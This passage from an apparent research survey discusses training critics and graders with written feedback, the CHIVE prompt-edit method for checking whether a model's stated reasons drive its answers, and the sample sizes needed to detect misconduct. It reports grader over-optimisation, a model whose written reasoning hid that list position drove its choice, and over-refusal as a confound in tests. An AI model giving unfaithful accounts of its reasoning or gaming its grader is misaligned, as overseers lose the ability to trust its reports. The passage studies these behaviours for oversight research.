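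Yu and colleagues trained critics on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. For comparison, they trained other critics on a judge's choice of the better critique, made without seeing revisions. GPT-4 then compared the original answers to new prompts with their revised versions. The table shows the revisions' average win rate, counting ties as half a win.

| Critic | Untrained | Trained on which critique looked better | Trained on utility |
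|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |

An untrained LLaMA-3-70B reached 82.2%, so the trained 8B critic beat a model almost nine times its size. But revising without any critic scored 72.6%, so the best critic's comments added only about 12 points. The original answers averaged 5.25 out of 10, which left them more room to improve than an acceptable answer would usually have.

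People also judged 200 cases for the LLaMA-3-8B critics. They preferred the revisions from the utility-trained critic to those from the appearance-trained one by 47.5% to 27.0%, but its critiques by only 38.0% to 29.5%. A critique that reads well may not be one that a model can use. Critics trained on appearance tended to be more thorough, but their suggestions were vaguer and sometimes wrong. The utility-trained critic was more accurate and described specific steps. Both are sensible for human reviewers too. On the 40 dialogue cases, which are closest to advice, people slightly preferred the revisions from the appearance-trained critic, but 40 cases are too few to draw a conclusion.

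An answer can improve on revision even if the reviewer's comment didn't help. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average these critiques improved the same model's revisions little more than smaller critics' did. They therefore had a judge read the prompt, answer, critique and revision, and score whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the model followed it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. An 8B critic trained on this score beat both an untrained 120B critic and critics trained only on the quality of the critique or of the revision.

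*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) uses a simpler control, in which a model makes a second attempt at a task with the same computing budget but no critique. Throughout training, second attempts gained more with a critique than without one. Comments on acceptable answers need this control because a second draft may be better even without advice.

Critics can also learn when to write less. In *ProCrit* (2026), a paper on detecting sarcasm, part of the critic's reward treats feedback as neutral if it brings no observable improvement, so generic remarks don't increase that part of the reward.

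### Asking the expert again

A comment can become out of date as the model learns. Once every answer about the January sale mentions the people who would be misled, another request to mention them can only add repetition. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, propose a training cycle for when expert time is limited. An automated grader, based on the same model as the policy, scores answers during reinforcement learning. Training stops when an expert's scores show that over-optimisation has begun. The expert then writes new comments on the model's current answers, the developer uses them to update the grader, and training resumes. Stopping early matters because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

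They tried this on Qwen3-8B writing short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 planning experiments in AI safety. Stronger Claude models played the expert. To measure success, they calculated how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{J_{\text{method}} - J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{start}}}$$

J is the average score the expert gives, and the top level, J_expert, is the average reached by training directly on the expert's scores. This training raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, but it used far more expert judgements than a developer could practically collect from people.

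| Grader | Stories, share recovered | Plans, share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader, no comments | 8% | 39% |
| Comments turned into a rubric | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on the expert's comments and scores | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| The same, with more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

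The rubric helped the weaker model but not Haiku, while fine-tuning the grader helped both. In the stories experiment, a grader trained only on the expert's written feedback did as well as one also trained on the scores. A grader trained only on the scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps of every update, despite having much more data.

This is good evidence that comments contain information that scores leave out, even when no answer is simply right or wrong. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of comments, because the graders trained on them also wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the scores-only grader gave just a number. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and a model's comments may be more consistent than a human expert's.

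Ye and Benton tested graders that learn from examples in a prompt. They chose the example answers at random, from those the grader scored inconsistently, or from those on which it disagreed with the expert. The graders matched the expert about equally well in all three cases. Using inconsistency to choose which answers to comment on may therefore bring less benefit than the human evidence suggests. However, Ye and Benton measured the grader's consistency, not the policy's, and didn't look for answers that passed for a poor reason.

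### Does the stated reason affect the advice?

A developer can test a model's stated reason by editing the prompt so that the reason no longer applies. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this in a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits):

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a single answer. This question stays fixed.
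3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It tries 5 to 15 edits.
4. A judge model assesses how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, and its written reasoning was that the show is famous. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers, so the show's position had mattered far more than the written reasoning suggested.

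A reviewer could test the January sale in the same way. The fixed question would be whether the answer advises against the December entry. These are the results to expect if only one consideration drives the advice:

| Edit to the prompt | If legality drives it | If misleading people drives it |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Advises against | Advises against |
| A lawyer has confirmed that the entry is legal, but lenders won't know about it | Changes | Stays the same |
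| Everyone who will see the figures knows the real date, but the entry still breaks a law | Stays the same | Changes |
| The company sells furniture instead of software | Stays the same | Stays the same |

If neither of the middle edits changes the advice, either reason alone may be enough to produce it. An extra edit that removes both reasons would test this. The edits have to be realistic and change nothing else, which is harder for advice than for the order of a list.

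With 30 answers, a small change in the rate may be due to chance. If the true rate is 50% both times, two sets of 30 will differ by at least 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time. Karvonen and colleagues built a test set from these experiments, counting an edit as having an effect only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. A full investigation cost about $1–2 in fees for the investigator and judge, so checking a few dozen common reasons is affordable.

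Asking a model to explain itself isn't a good substitute for running an edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the explanations from these investigations. The trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effect of an edit, but they misled strong models because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports more success with a separate "observer" role inside the model, which learns to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. Part of its training used CHIVE's method. Given one case of misconduct and one innocent case, the observer ranked them correctly about 91% of the time on average, compared with 78% when researchers asked the assistant directly. An observer could suggest which answers to investigate, but a reviewer who can edit the prompt should still run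 the edited version.

### An experiment with four training sets

Prompt edits test the reasons behind one kind of answer. To learn whether comments on acceptable answers also improve a model's behavior in other situations, a developer has to train and compare several models. Kutasov and colleagues came closest to this test with their rewritten advice, but a rewrite can change reasons, style and length together. Elsewhere in their work, they told the model rewriting their training documents not to focus on formatting. That instruction may limit style changes, but it doesn't measure their effect.

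Four versions of the same acceptable answers would separate these effects:

| Training set | Difference from the original answers |
|---|---|
| Original answers | None |
| Style revisions | New wording, order and tone, with the same verdict, reasons and next steps |
| Reason revisions | Better reasons and conditions, with the opening, tone and format left alone |
| Length-matched controls | Neutral detail, such as how to arrange the meeting with the manager, added until the answers are as long as the reason revisions |

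Every model should start from the same weights and train on the same prompts for the same number of passes. Before training, someone who doesn't know what each set is for should check that the answers are still acceptable and that the style revisions and length controls contain no new reasons.

The main measure should be how the model acts in situations unlike the training prompts. Since the training data consists of advice, a test could give the model access to a company's accounts and a sales target to meet. The test should also include harmless requests, such as correcting a sale that someone entered in the wrong month, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look well behaved.

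Next comes blind human preference. People compare answers from two of the trained models without knowing which is which, and the developer separates the effect of style with a statistical model:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\Delta L + c\,\Delta F$$

P is the chance that a reader prefers the answer from the model trained on reason revisions, ΔL is how much longer that answer is, and ΔF is how much more formatting it has. The number a measures the preference when both answers have the same length and amount of formatting. If a is 0.2, readers would choose that model's answer 55% of the time. Detecting a preference that small takes about 780 independent comparisons, even without adjusting for style. Tone is harder to measure than length, so the developer could also have both answers rewritten in the same plain style and check that their meaning hasn't changed.

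Finally, the developer should report changes in average length, the use of lists and headings, and how often answers share an opening or a stock phrase. If the reason-trained model behaves better in the new situations than the other three, it probably learned something from the reasons that carries over. That is unlikely if the length controls do just as well. If readers prefer its answers but its conduct stays the same, the revisions have improved its advice without any sign of a wider change in values.

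Misconduct in such tests can be rare, so the number of test scenarios matters. Kutasov and colleagues reported rates of about 3% and 1% for two of their better datasets. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, each model needs approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent scenarios, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With rates of 3% and 1%, n is about 770, which would produce roughly 23 cases of misconduct from one model and 8 from the other. By contrast, about 50 scenarios would be enough to detect a fall from 19% to 1%.

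Comparing the reason-trained model with each of the other three makes a false positive more likely than a single comparison would. A standard correction, which replaces 1.96 with 2.39, raises n to about 1,025. Repeated answers to the same scenario also provide less information than answers to new ones. With ten answers per scenario and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the developer would need 2.8 times as many answers, or about 2,900 from each model across 290 scenarios.

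Testing more scenarios can't correct for luck in training. Ye and Benton saw significant variation between runs that used identical data and different random seeds. Suppose the misconduct rate varies between such runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With one run per training set, the difference between two sets would have a standard error of 1.4 points even if the developer tested unlimited scenarios, so a two-point fall could easily be luck. Three runs per set would reduce the error to 0.8 points but would require training twelve models instead of four.
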